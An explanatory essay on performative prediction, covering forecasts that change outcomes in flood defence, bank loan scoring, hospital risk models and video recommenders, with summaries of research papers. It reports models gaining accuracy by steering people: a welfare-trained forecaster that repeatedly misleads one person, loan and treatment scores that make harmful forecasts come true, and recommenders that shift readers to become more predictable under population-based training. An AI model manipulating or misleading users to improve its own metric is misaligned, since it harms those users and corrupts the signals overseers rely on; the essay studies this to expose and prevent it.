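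This theorem is about simulated people who always calculate their best response. Real people don't always do this. In the fake predictor experiment, 43% gave up a dollar, and real people might also pay for the wall out of decency.

Góis and colleagues also let people's trust in the forecast vary. After every round, each person compares the forecast with their own expectations and relies more on whichever better matched their neighbours' behaviour. In simulations of 20 people, a predictor trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the group needed only a few people to contribute. A predictor trained for the group's welfare got more people to cooperate, but its forecasts were less accurate, and its training relied on knowing the rule people used to decide.

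Welfare and accuracy can conflict, as in an example with three people in a row. Each person shares a risk with their immediate neighbours, and a group is safe only if at least two-thirds of its members pay. Each person at an end is therefore safe only if they and the middle person both pay. The middle person is safe once both neighbours pay, so she would rather not pay. All three will pay only if the forecaster misleads her into thinking that one neighbour won't, and she trusts the forecast less each time this happens. For some settings, Góis and colleagues show that the best strategy for welfare is to mislead her until her trust runs low, regain it with a surprisingly accurate forecast, and then mislead her again.

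## A loan model retrained on the borrowers it scored

In the flood-wall game, a forecaster that kept retraining on what people had just done could end up with accurate forecasts and no wall. Banks retrain their loan models in a similar way. A bank trains a model on past loans to predict which customers will default, then charges those it rates as riskier more interest, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a second effect, in which people who know how the scoring works alter their finances to look safer. The bank might handle the first effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate. The second is harder to handle because it breaks the patterns the model learned from old loans.

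The usual remedy is to retrain on newer loans whenever the old model stops fitting. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether the retraining ever ends and how good the final model is. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, started this field of machine learning.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it gives to income. The distribution map D assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ) of the data the bank will see if it uses that model. The map is the counterpart, for a whole model, of the reaction function for a single forecast, and it covers changes in customers' features as well as in whether they repay. The basic theory assumes that this distribution depends only on the model in use, not on the models the bank used before.

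Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the model's average loss on data from D(θ), the distribution that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

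Suppose a group of customers look alike on paper, so the bank gives them all the same score θ, its estimate of their chance of default. Suppose also that they default with probability 0.1 + 0.5θ. This reaction function is the distribution map. The bank measures loss by squared error, the square of the difference between the score and the outcome, where default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. On any fixed set of loans, the score with the lowest squared error is the default rate, so each retraining replaces the score with the default rate from the previous round.

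If the bank starts with a score of 0.6, 40% of the group default. The next score is 0.4, and then 30% default. The scores continue with 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and tend to 0.2. At a score of 0.2, 20% default, so the model is stable, with an average squared error of 0.16. The optimal score is 0, at which 10% of the group default and the average squared error is 0.10.

The bank can check whether a model is stable by using it, collecting the data and retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to check, because the bank would have to know what data every other model would produce.

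### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The paper measures this difference by the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.

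The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the model. When γ is large, the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, and a small change in the data can't move its lowest point far.

The theorem requires ε to be smaller than γ/β. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεd. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is less than one, repeated retraining makes all possible models converge to a single model.

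In the loan example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5. The score's distance from the stable score of 0.2 halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. It falls below 0.01 after six rounds. If customers reacted more strongly, with a default rate of 0.01 + 0.95θ, the stable score would still be 0.2, but the bank would need 72 rounds to get that close.

At or above the threshold, retraining may never settle on a model. Suppose the bank gives debt advice to customers with high scores, and the advice works so well that the default rate is 1 − θ. Then ε equals γ/β exactly. If the bank starts with a score of 0.6, it moves to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and never reaches the stable score of 0.5. Retraining can also swing between the two most extreme models if the loss is linear, however weakly the data react to the model.

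A bank could find the score of 0.5 in another way, for instance by averaging its last two scores. Finding a stable model can be much harder when the model has many parameters, as real credit models do. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above one, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The result describes the worst case, and it holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

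A bank could also penalize large weights, which raises γ until the condition holds. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the stable models worth finding.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the loan example L is 1, so the limit is 0.5, and the scores of 0.2 and 0 are well within it. But scores only run from 0 to 1, so this limit is not very informative.

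### A simulated bank

To test the theorem, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a bank using the credit records of 18,357 people from a dataset on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. They chose the records so that about 45% of the people had defaulted. The bank predicted default from ten features with logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability.

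Customers could alter three of the features: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each customer changed each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the score. A larger ε means features are easier to change.

The researchers set γ to 1000 divided by the number of people, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value they tried in that range. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with two features, retraining ended close to the optimal model for a small ε and jumped back and forth for a large one.

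They also tried taking one small step towards a better model each round instead of retraining fully. This converged for small values of ε, even though none of those values met the stricter condition the theory sets for this method. So a bank that fails the condition may still find that its model settles.

The simulation used data on real people but generated their reactions with a formula, and it assumed that changing a feature had no effect on whether a customer repaid. It therefore tests the case in which customers game the score, but not the case in which a high score causes default.

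### Learning and steering

There are two ways to reduce performative risk. If φ is the model that the bank uses now, the risk of switching to θ can be split into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the word, lowers the first part, and steering lowers the part in brackets, which is the change in loss from moving the data.

The loan group has a stable score of 0.2, and 20% of its present customers default, which gives an error of 0.16. Switching to a score of 0 would raise the error on these customers to 0.20, so a bank that only learns will not switch. But the switch would also lower interest rates and cut defaults to 10%, which would reduce the error from 0.20 to 0.10. A bank that counts this steering effect will therefore switch.

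In this case steering is good for the customers. A riskier group defaults with probability 0.4 + 0.5θ. Its stable score is 0.8, with an error of 0.16. Its optimal score is 1, which raises the default rate to 90% and has an error of 0.10. Steering reduces the error by the same amount as before, but this time by making more people default.

With a slope of 0.5, the optimal score is 0 for any group whose default rate at a score of 0 is below 25%, and 1 for any group whose rate is above that. A group that starts at 24% gets a score of 0 and 24% of its borrowers default, while a group that starts at 26% gets a score of 1 and 76% default. A bank that chose scores for accuracy alone would therefore widen the gap between these groups from 2 percentage points to 52.

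When customers react less strongly, the optimal score is not extreme, but it is still exaggerated. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, with numbers added, a group given the score θ defaults with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ. The stable score is 0.75 and the optimal score is about 0.83. At the optimal score about 77% of the group default, so the bank overstates the risk by more than six points because this lowers its error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasting the true probability would minimize the expected error if the forecast did not affect the outcome, but here it does.

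Ordinary retraining leaves out the part in brackets, so it gives the bank's model no incentive to steer borrowers. The model's scores still influence whether they default. At the stable score of 0.8, the riskier group defaults twice as often as it would at a score of 0, and the score exactly matches the group's default rate.

The incentive can return if the bank compares models after using them, as it did when the developer kept the more accurate of two rules in the two-box game. A bank that tried a score of 0.8 for the riskier group in some branches and 1 in others would keep the score of 1, under which 90% of the group defaults.

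A bank's potential gain from steering its customers also depends on how much control it has over them. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a way to measure such control for digital platforms.

### When the stable model is the worst one

A bank can lose a great deal by settling for a stable model, despite the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, and the gap between that risk and the best model's can be arbitrarily large.

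This can happen when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, so that customers react strongly but retraining still converges. In the loan example, that means a slope between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a group defaults with probability 0.2 + 0.6θ. Retraining leads to a score of 0.5, at which half the group defaults. Each borrower's outcome is then as unpredictable as a coin flip, and the error is 0.25. A score of 0 leads to 20% default and a score of 1 leads to 80%, with an error of 0.20 in both cases. Every other score has a lower error than the stable score of 0.5.

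Miller and colleagues also proved that performative risk is convex at or below γ/2β, given a further condition that the loan example meets, but may not be convex above it. Convex means that the graph never curves downwards, so a bank that could measure performative risk could find the lowest point by always moving downhill. Above γ/2β, moving downhill can lead to different places from different starting points. It does here, since scores below 0.5 lead to 0 and scores above 0.5 lead to 1.

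In another of the paper's examples, every model is stable. In the loan version, a group's default rate always equals its score. A score of 0.1 produces 10% default, a score of 0.9 produces 90% default, and retraining changes neither. The bank can't choose between these scores by their accuracy on its own data, so the first model it happened to use determines how many people default.

Miller and colleagues suggest a two-stage method for finding the optimal model instead. The bank first deploys random models and records how people respond. It then uses the records to estimate the distribution map, and picks the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. They tested the method on the simulated bank, running each experiment 50 times. The method was only slightly less accurate when ε was 100, far above the threshold, than when ε was 0.0001. Methods that look for a stable model stopped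 improving after about 10,000 samples.

The two-stage method also did better than these methods at ε = 0.0001, which the paper presents as further evidence against stable models. That seems doubtful, because customers barely change their features at such a low ε, so the stable and optimal models should be almost the same. The difference probably comes more from how well each method had been tuned or had converged.

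Whatever its accuracy, the two-stage method is not prediction-only, because the bank chooses scores for their effects on customers.

### What the bank's records can show

A bank with a stable model will find nothing in its data that contradicts the model. It gives the low-risk group a score of 0.2, and 20% of them default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. The records fit the true reaction, 0.1 + 0.5θ, but they fit equally well with a 20% default rate that doesn't depend on the score.

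Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when a bank could use past records alone to tell these apart. They assumed that scores affect whether customers repay but don't change their features. They proposed training a second model to predict repayment from a customer's features and score. This generally fails if the first model always gives the same score to the same features, because the bank then never sees how a given kind of customer behaves with a different score.

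They found three situations in which it can work. In one, the scores include some randomness, so similar people get different scores. In another, the scores come in steps, such as risk bands, so people with nearly identical finances can fall on either side of a boundary. In the third, the scoring model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and repayment, which allows the second model to separate the effect of the score from that of the features. All three require the bank to have recorded each customer's score, as well as their features and whether they repaid.

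In the loan example, retraining provides the missing evidence. The bank saw 40% of borrowers default at a score of 0.6 and 30% at a score of 0.4, which gives the slope of 0.5 if nothing else changed between the rounds. But a bank that keeps only its latest data loses this evidence, and retraining provides no more once the score has settled.

Knowing the slope lets the bank steer borrowers, but it is also the only way for the bank to find out that its high scores are causing defaults. The bank needs the same records to avoid harming borrowers as it would need to manipulate them.

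### Stability without limits on how people react

The theorem about retraining assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on people. Banks often break this assumption by using a cut-off. Suppose that customers with a score above 0.5 get a payment plan and never default, while everyone else always defaults. As with the election in which the vote jumped at a forecast of 50%, no score is stable, and retraining makes the score swing between 0 and 1.

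Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the bank choose at random among several models. Their result uses regret, a concept from online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model as each new piece of data arrives. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero.

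They proved that if a bank runs any such algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has used, the mixture is performatively stable, up to an error equal to the average regret. This is because the mixture produces, on average, the same data the algorithm saw while running. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on those data, which is what stability requires. The argument works however people react, and covers changes in their features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo's earlier result, which used K29, covered only changes in outcomes.

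Many common methods have no regret under suitable conditions on the loss. One is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the payment plan example, the bank's score is then the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it is about finding a single stable model.

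The result also extends to several lenders whose scores affect the same customers. Earlier work had required the square root of the sum of the squares of the lenders' factors εβ/γ to be less than one, a condition that four lenders with a factor of 0.5 each would fail. Farina and Perdomo require only that each lender run a no-regret algorithm. Another version covers customers who are still affected by old scores, such as someone who is poorer this year because of a high interest rate last year.

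With the payment plan, the mixture's scores end up very close to 0.5. Everyone defaults in the rounds when the score is exactly 0.5, and nobody does when it is just above. The bank has no reason to change its method, although this tiny difference in score decides whether people can repay their loans. The mixture's error also tends towards the lowest possible in this case. Farina and Perdomo say that stable solutions can have the highest error in other cases, and they leave open which conditions would prevent this.

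### From a pilot to the whole population

So far the bank has learned from the same kind of people it later scores. In practice, it might try a model in one city before using it nationwide, and customers elsewhere might react differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how badly a model can do on the whole population after retraining on a sample that reacted to it.

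In the worst case, the predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. Suppose that in the pilot city, customers with high scores have no other lender, so they pay the higher rate and many default, which makes the model seem very accurate. In the rest of the country, such customers find cheaper loans elsewhere and use them to pay off the bank, so they rarely default. The pilot's good results came from its own effect on the people in it, and the bank could not tell this from the pilot data.

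If m of the n people in the sample change in response to the predictions, part of the bound grows with m/n. A larger sample does not shrink this part unless the share of people who react also shrinks. Repeated retraining on the sample can make the bound grow exponentially with the number of rounds if people react strongly enough. Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise using the original model, trained before anyone had reacted, for people outside the sample. The later data are still useful for estimating how many people will react.

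The researchers illustrated the bounds with German employment records. Employment services in several countries predict who is likely to stay unemployed and use the predictions to decide who gets job training, so the predictions can affect who stays unemployed. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had changed in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to a model, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that the model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3.

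That is a weak guarantee, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a log loss of about 0.69. Almost all of the 0.3 came from the 3% of people who had changed, and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. The figure is an upper limit, so the real gap could be far smaller. It also doesn't measure any actual system, because the records don't show what predictions, if any, the job centres had used.

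In a second exercise with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who got training found a job. The more people the simulated agency helped, the weaker the guarantee on its model became. An employment agency should presumably accept a weaker guarantee, since its purpose is to get people into work, not to predict accurately who will stay unemployed.

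## A hospital risk score that stays accurate while it harms patients

The employment agency in the last example helped the people with the worst forecasts. Hospitals often do the same, for instance by giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is scarce or has harsh side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients with good forecasts. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

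If a hospital withholds treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and the treatment would have helped them, the forecast comes true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens and whether a hospital's usual checks would reveal it. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

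### An AUC that rises as patients die

Suppose the centre has two groups of 100 patients and has always treated everyone. Six-month survival is 40% in the first group and 70% in the second. The model learns these rates, and the centre now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%. Without treatment, survival in the first group falls to 20%, so 20 more patients die. The centre still treats the second group, and its survival stays at 70%.

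Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who survived had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

When the centre treated everyone, 110 patients survived and 90 died, which makes 9,900 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranked 4,200 of these pairs correctly, because the survivor came from the second group and the other patient from the first. It tied on another 4,500, where both patients came from the same group. Ties count as half, so the AUC was (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900, or about 0.65. After the change, 90 patients survived and 110 died. The model ranked 5,600 pairs correctly and tied on 3,700, so the AUC rose to about 0.75.

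The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Withholding treatment widened the survival gap between the groups from 30 points to 50, which made patients easier to rank.

### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if deployment leaves a group of patients worse off. They proved their results for a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital treated either everyone or no one before deployment, and the mix of patients stays the same.

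If the hospital treats only the group with the better forecast, and the treatment doesn't hurt either group, the model is always self-fulfilling. Deploying the model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting or leads the hospital to treat a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on past data, so a model can do very well in validation studies, including at other hospitals, and still harm patients.

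A higher AUC can mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on whom the hospital treated before it began treating only patients with good forecasts. If it used to treat everyone, only the patients with poor forecasts lose treatment, and a higher AUC means that more of them are dying. If it used to treat no one, only the patients with good forecasts gain treatment, and a higher AUC means that they are doing even better.

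A useful model can also look as if it is failing. Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size have heart attacks, and a hospital starts giving the second group a drug that halves their risk. The AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that relied on the AUC might withdraw a model whose use was preventing 15 heart attacks per 100 people treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such benefits could explain some poor results for models already in use, and mention a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model.

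They also simulated many versions of the two-group setting. Even without extreme treatment effects, some deployments harmed patients while the AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require unusual conditions, but the simulations can't show how often it occurs in real hospitals.

### Calibration and retraining

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. The cancer centre's model is not calibrated after deployment, since only 20% of the first group survive. A calibration check would have caught this problem, which the AUC did not reveal, but researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC.

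Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect the outcome the model predicts. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far because a treatment can have harms that the predicted outcome leaves out. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the centre could stop treating the second group instead of the first. Survival would stay at 40% and 70%, the model would stay calibrated, and 100 patients would avoid the side effects.

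Losing calibration isn't a sign of harm either, since the heart attack model loses it because the drug works. When a model's performance slips, the usual advice is to update it. If the cancer centre retrains on its new records, the model predicts 20% survival for the first group, the centre keeps withholding treatment, and 20% survive. Deploying the retrained model changes nothing, so it is calibrated both before and after deployment, with an AUC of 0.75, even though the previous version harmed patients.

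The centre's new records also contain no treated patients from the first group, so the centre would not notice if radiotherapy improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, which might include people who have had stem-cell transplants. If advances in ECMO later improved their chances, the hospital would not find out.

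### Doctors' forecasts after cardiac arrest

Doctors' forecasts can have the same effect. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers asked 38 experts to review these cases, in groups of three or four, and estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

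At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), but all the experts did so in only 227 (16%). With a threshold of 10%, the figures fall to 203 and 18 cases. These results suggest that some patients died who might have recovered, but that most had little chance. The estimates are opinions about an outcome nobody can observe, and the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

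The same deaths enter the records that researchers use to study who recovers. If researchers count every patient who died after doctors withdrew life support as someone who could not have recovered, past pessimistic forecasts become evidence for new ones. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies because doctors withdrew treatment. The second kind causes no additional deaths, but it still prevents doctors from learning whether their forecast was right.

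### Fixed points can be bad for patients

The retrained model's forecast of 20% is a fixed point, and the model is performatively stable, like the loan model that had stopped changing. With a cut-off of 50%, the first group has no other fixed point, because a forecast of 40% also leads the centre to withhold treatment.

With a treatment cut-off of 30%, two different survival forecasts would each prove correct. A centre that had always treated these patients would forecast 40%, keep treating them, and be right. A centre that had never treated them would forecast 20%, withhold treatment, and also be right. The patients are the same and the forecasts differ only because of past practice, but twice as many patients survive at the first centre. Choosing by accuracy would favour the 20% forecast, whose average squared error is 0.16 against 0.24 for the 40% forecast, just as it favoured the more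 harmful score for the bank's riskier borrowers.

Forecasts of low risk can cause a different problem. In the 1990s, researchers found that a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a low risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, more asthma patients would have died than it predicted. Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that this mistake would at least show up in the data, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk looks like a success.

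They then imagine a forecaster who cares only about being right and anticipates how doctors will react. Suppose 25% of asthma patients die if doctors send them home and 5% die if doctors admit them. Suppose also that the share of patients doctors admit rises steadily with the forecast, from none at 0% to all at 40%. Announcing a risk of p then leads to a death rate of 25% − p/2. The only forecast that comes true is about 17%. Announcing 40% would be badly wrong, but only 5% of the patients would die, less than a third as many as under the accurate forecast.

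Deliberately exaggerating the risk is a poor solution. Zezulka and Genin argue that decision-makers who notice that forecasts are being used to steer them will stop taking the forecasts at face value. The exaggeration then stops working, and the forecasts no longer give anyone useful information.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

A better solution is to predict what would happen under each available treatment. For the asthma patients, the model would predict a 25% risk of death if they are sent home and a 5% risk if they are admitted. Publishing both forecasts would not make either one false, because the doctor's choice only determines which one applies. This assumes that the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, and not, for instance, by making the patient lose hope.

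Such predictions are also useful to people who disagree about who should get help. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over whether job training should go to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment or to those at moderate risk, who supposedly benefit more. A single risk score can't settle this, but their earlier study of Swiss records found that training tended to help high-risk people more, so both sides could support giving it to them.

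Ordinary risk scores don't estimate the effects of treatment, even when treatment is one of their inputs. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If she enters that she doesn't take the medication, the predicted risk falls to 8%, but stopping the medication would not lower her actual risk. The prediction probably falls because people who take the medication have often had high blood pressure in the past, and the model doesn't include that history.

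Training only on untreated patients has the same flaw, because they differ from the people whose treatment is still undecided. Training only on treated patients is no better. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for ECMO patients. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

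Predicting the outcome of each treatment requires the right data as well as a different model. Randomised trials provide such data, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Researchers who use ordinary records have to assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. But a doctor's impression that a patient looked frail, for example, may never be recorded.

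The cancer centre had always given everyone radiotherapy, so it has no records of how patients do without it. To provide that data, some patients would have to go without radiotherapy. Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding a recommended treatment to collect data raises ethical problems.

### Testing a score in a trial

Even a model that predicts the outcome of each treatment may not help if doctors misread or ignore it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployment in a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors get access to the model and then compare outcomes for all the patients. In the cancer example, the trial would show a harm that the AUC did not, because 45% of patients would survive where doctors used the model and 55% where they didn't.

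Such a trial is expensive. Even if researchers could randomise individual patients, they would need about 390 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Randomising doctors usually takes more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing survival before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital might explain any difference. A trial's average can also hide harm to a small group, and its result may not hold after the hospital retrains the model or changes the cut-off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave safe model updating to future work.

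Regulators don't yet routinely require this kind of evidence. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency recommend monitoring models after release, but mainly for predictive performance.

### Who is responsible for the harm

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025), Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue that performative predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators, policy-makers and the organisations that deploy the predictions. They say research on the ethics of algorithms has focused on bias and discrimination and largely neglected this problem.

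*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) had made an earlier, fuller argument about the risk scores courts use to predict reoffending. In its hypothetical case, a high score leads a judge to send an 18-year-old to prison. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills someone for the gang. The score was correct, but only because prison made him dangerous. Checking scores against later convictions can't reveal this, because it shows whether a forecast came true but not why.

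They conclude that developers and users have a duty to make sure that a tool predicts only what would happen independently of its predictions, and a duty to answer for any harm if they fail. A hospital model that predicts the outcome of each treatment comes close to meeting the first duty.

A Wisconsin court cited a man's high risk scores when it refused him probation, but later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that, to find out whether the scores made a difference, the court should have asked whether it would have imposed the same sentence if they had been different. A hospital can ask the same question about a doctor who says a score merely confirmed her own judgement.

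Responsibility for the harm is harder to assign. Zezulka and Genin note that the asthma patients could have died even though their earlier care was good, the model was accurate by the usual standards, and everyone involved behaved responsibly. This suggests that the usual standards are too weak. Developers are best placed to know which treatments the training records reflect, and hospitals know how their doctors use the score, so neither can rule out harm alone. Khosrowi and colleagues propose that they share the responsibility, which seems right, although it also lets each blame the other.

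Removing risk scores would not solve the problem, because judges and doctors also make forecasts in their heads and act on them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen think a tool has one advantage, since people can at least in principle examine its effects on decisions and rule out the harmful ones.

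## A recommender trained to predict clicks

A doctor can overrule a risk score before it affects a patient, but usually nobody reviews a video site's click predictions before they affect what a visitor sees. Software estimates how likely the visitor is to click each clip, puts the clips with the highest estimates at the top of the page, and adds the resulting clicks to the data used to train its next version.

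Suppose the site's engineers judge the recommender only by the squared error of its click predictions. Half the visitors are cooking fans, who click 90% of the cooking clips they see. The other half are browsers, who click half of whatever they see. Even a model that predicts these rates exactly has an average error of 0.09 on the fans and 0.25 on the browsers, or 0.17 overall. If the browsers left the site or became cooking fans, the error would fall to 0.09, even though the model had learned nothing new about anyone.

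Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. The shift can change who uses a service, as when the browsers leave, or what its users like, as when the browsers become fans. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes crashes rarer, which is its purpose. The click predictor's score, however, improves in a way its engineers did not intend.

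### How selection exposes a hidden incentive

Ordinary training compares a prediction with a click that has already happened, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. No prediction can change a past click, so these adjustments don't favour predictions that make visitors easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to shift visitors as present, because doing so would improve the score, but hidden, because the training method doesn't teach the model to do it. They asked whether a different training method could expose the incentive without changing how the model is scored.

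The simplest test is a guessing game with two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero would be the best guess for each if guesses didn't affect the numbers. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second adds about 0.25 to the error on the first but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

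With ordinary training, the program kept guessing close to zero, because a higher guess only increases the error in the current round. The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes a model's settings by training many copies side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. If one copy's guess drifts above 0.5, its later error falls and the procedure duplicates it. With many copies and frequent selection, the programs often ended up guessing above 0.5.

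The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The training method was set to count only the current round, so the program should have learned to defect. It did under ordinary training, but it often cooperated under population-based training.

This happened even when the procedure selected copies after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. A copy that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, and it benefits from its own past move. If one copy in a group of cooperators switches to defecting, it scores 0.5 in that round but −0.5 in the next, when the cooperators score 0.

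Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from the rewards that came with it, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection among copies. This required a specially chosen starting point, but it means that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, in which each copy of the program moves to a different copy of the environment after every round. A program that guesses above 0.5 then makes the next round easier for a different program, so it gains no advantage over the others. In both tests, context swapping brought the programs' behaviour close to that produced by ordinary training. The main exception was with 10 copies and selection after every round, where the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

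### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network picks an article for the top slot, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article makes that type of reader more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the topic already interested them. These effects occur whatever the training method, so every recommender in the simulation changes its readers.

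The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 copies of the recommender, with and without selection. Selection favoured the most accurate copies every ten steps. The readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is better at finding what they like, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the effect. The pattern held as long as the readers began roughly evenly divided among the types and the readership changed faster than individual interests. Because the researchers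 made up the strength of both effects, the simulation shows that selection can expose the incentive, but not how strong it would be on a real site.

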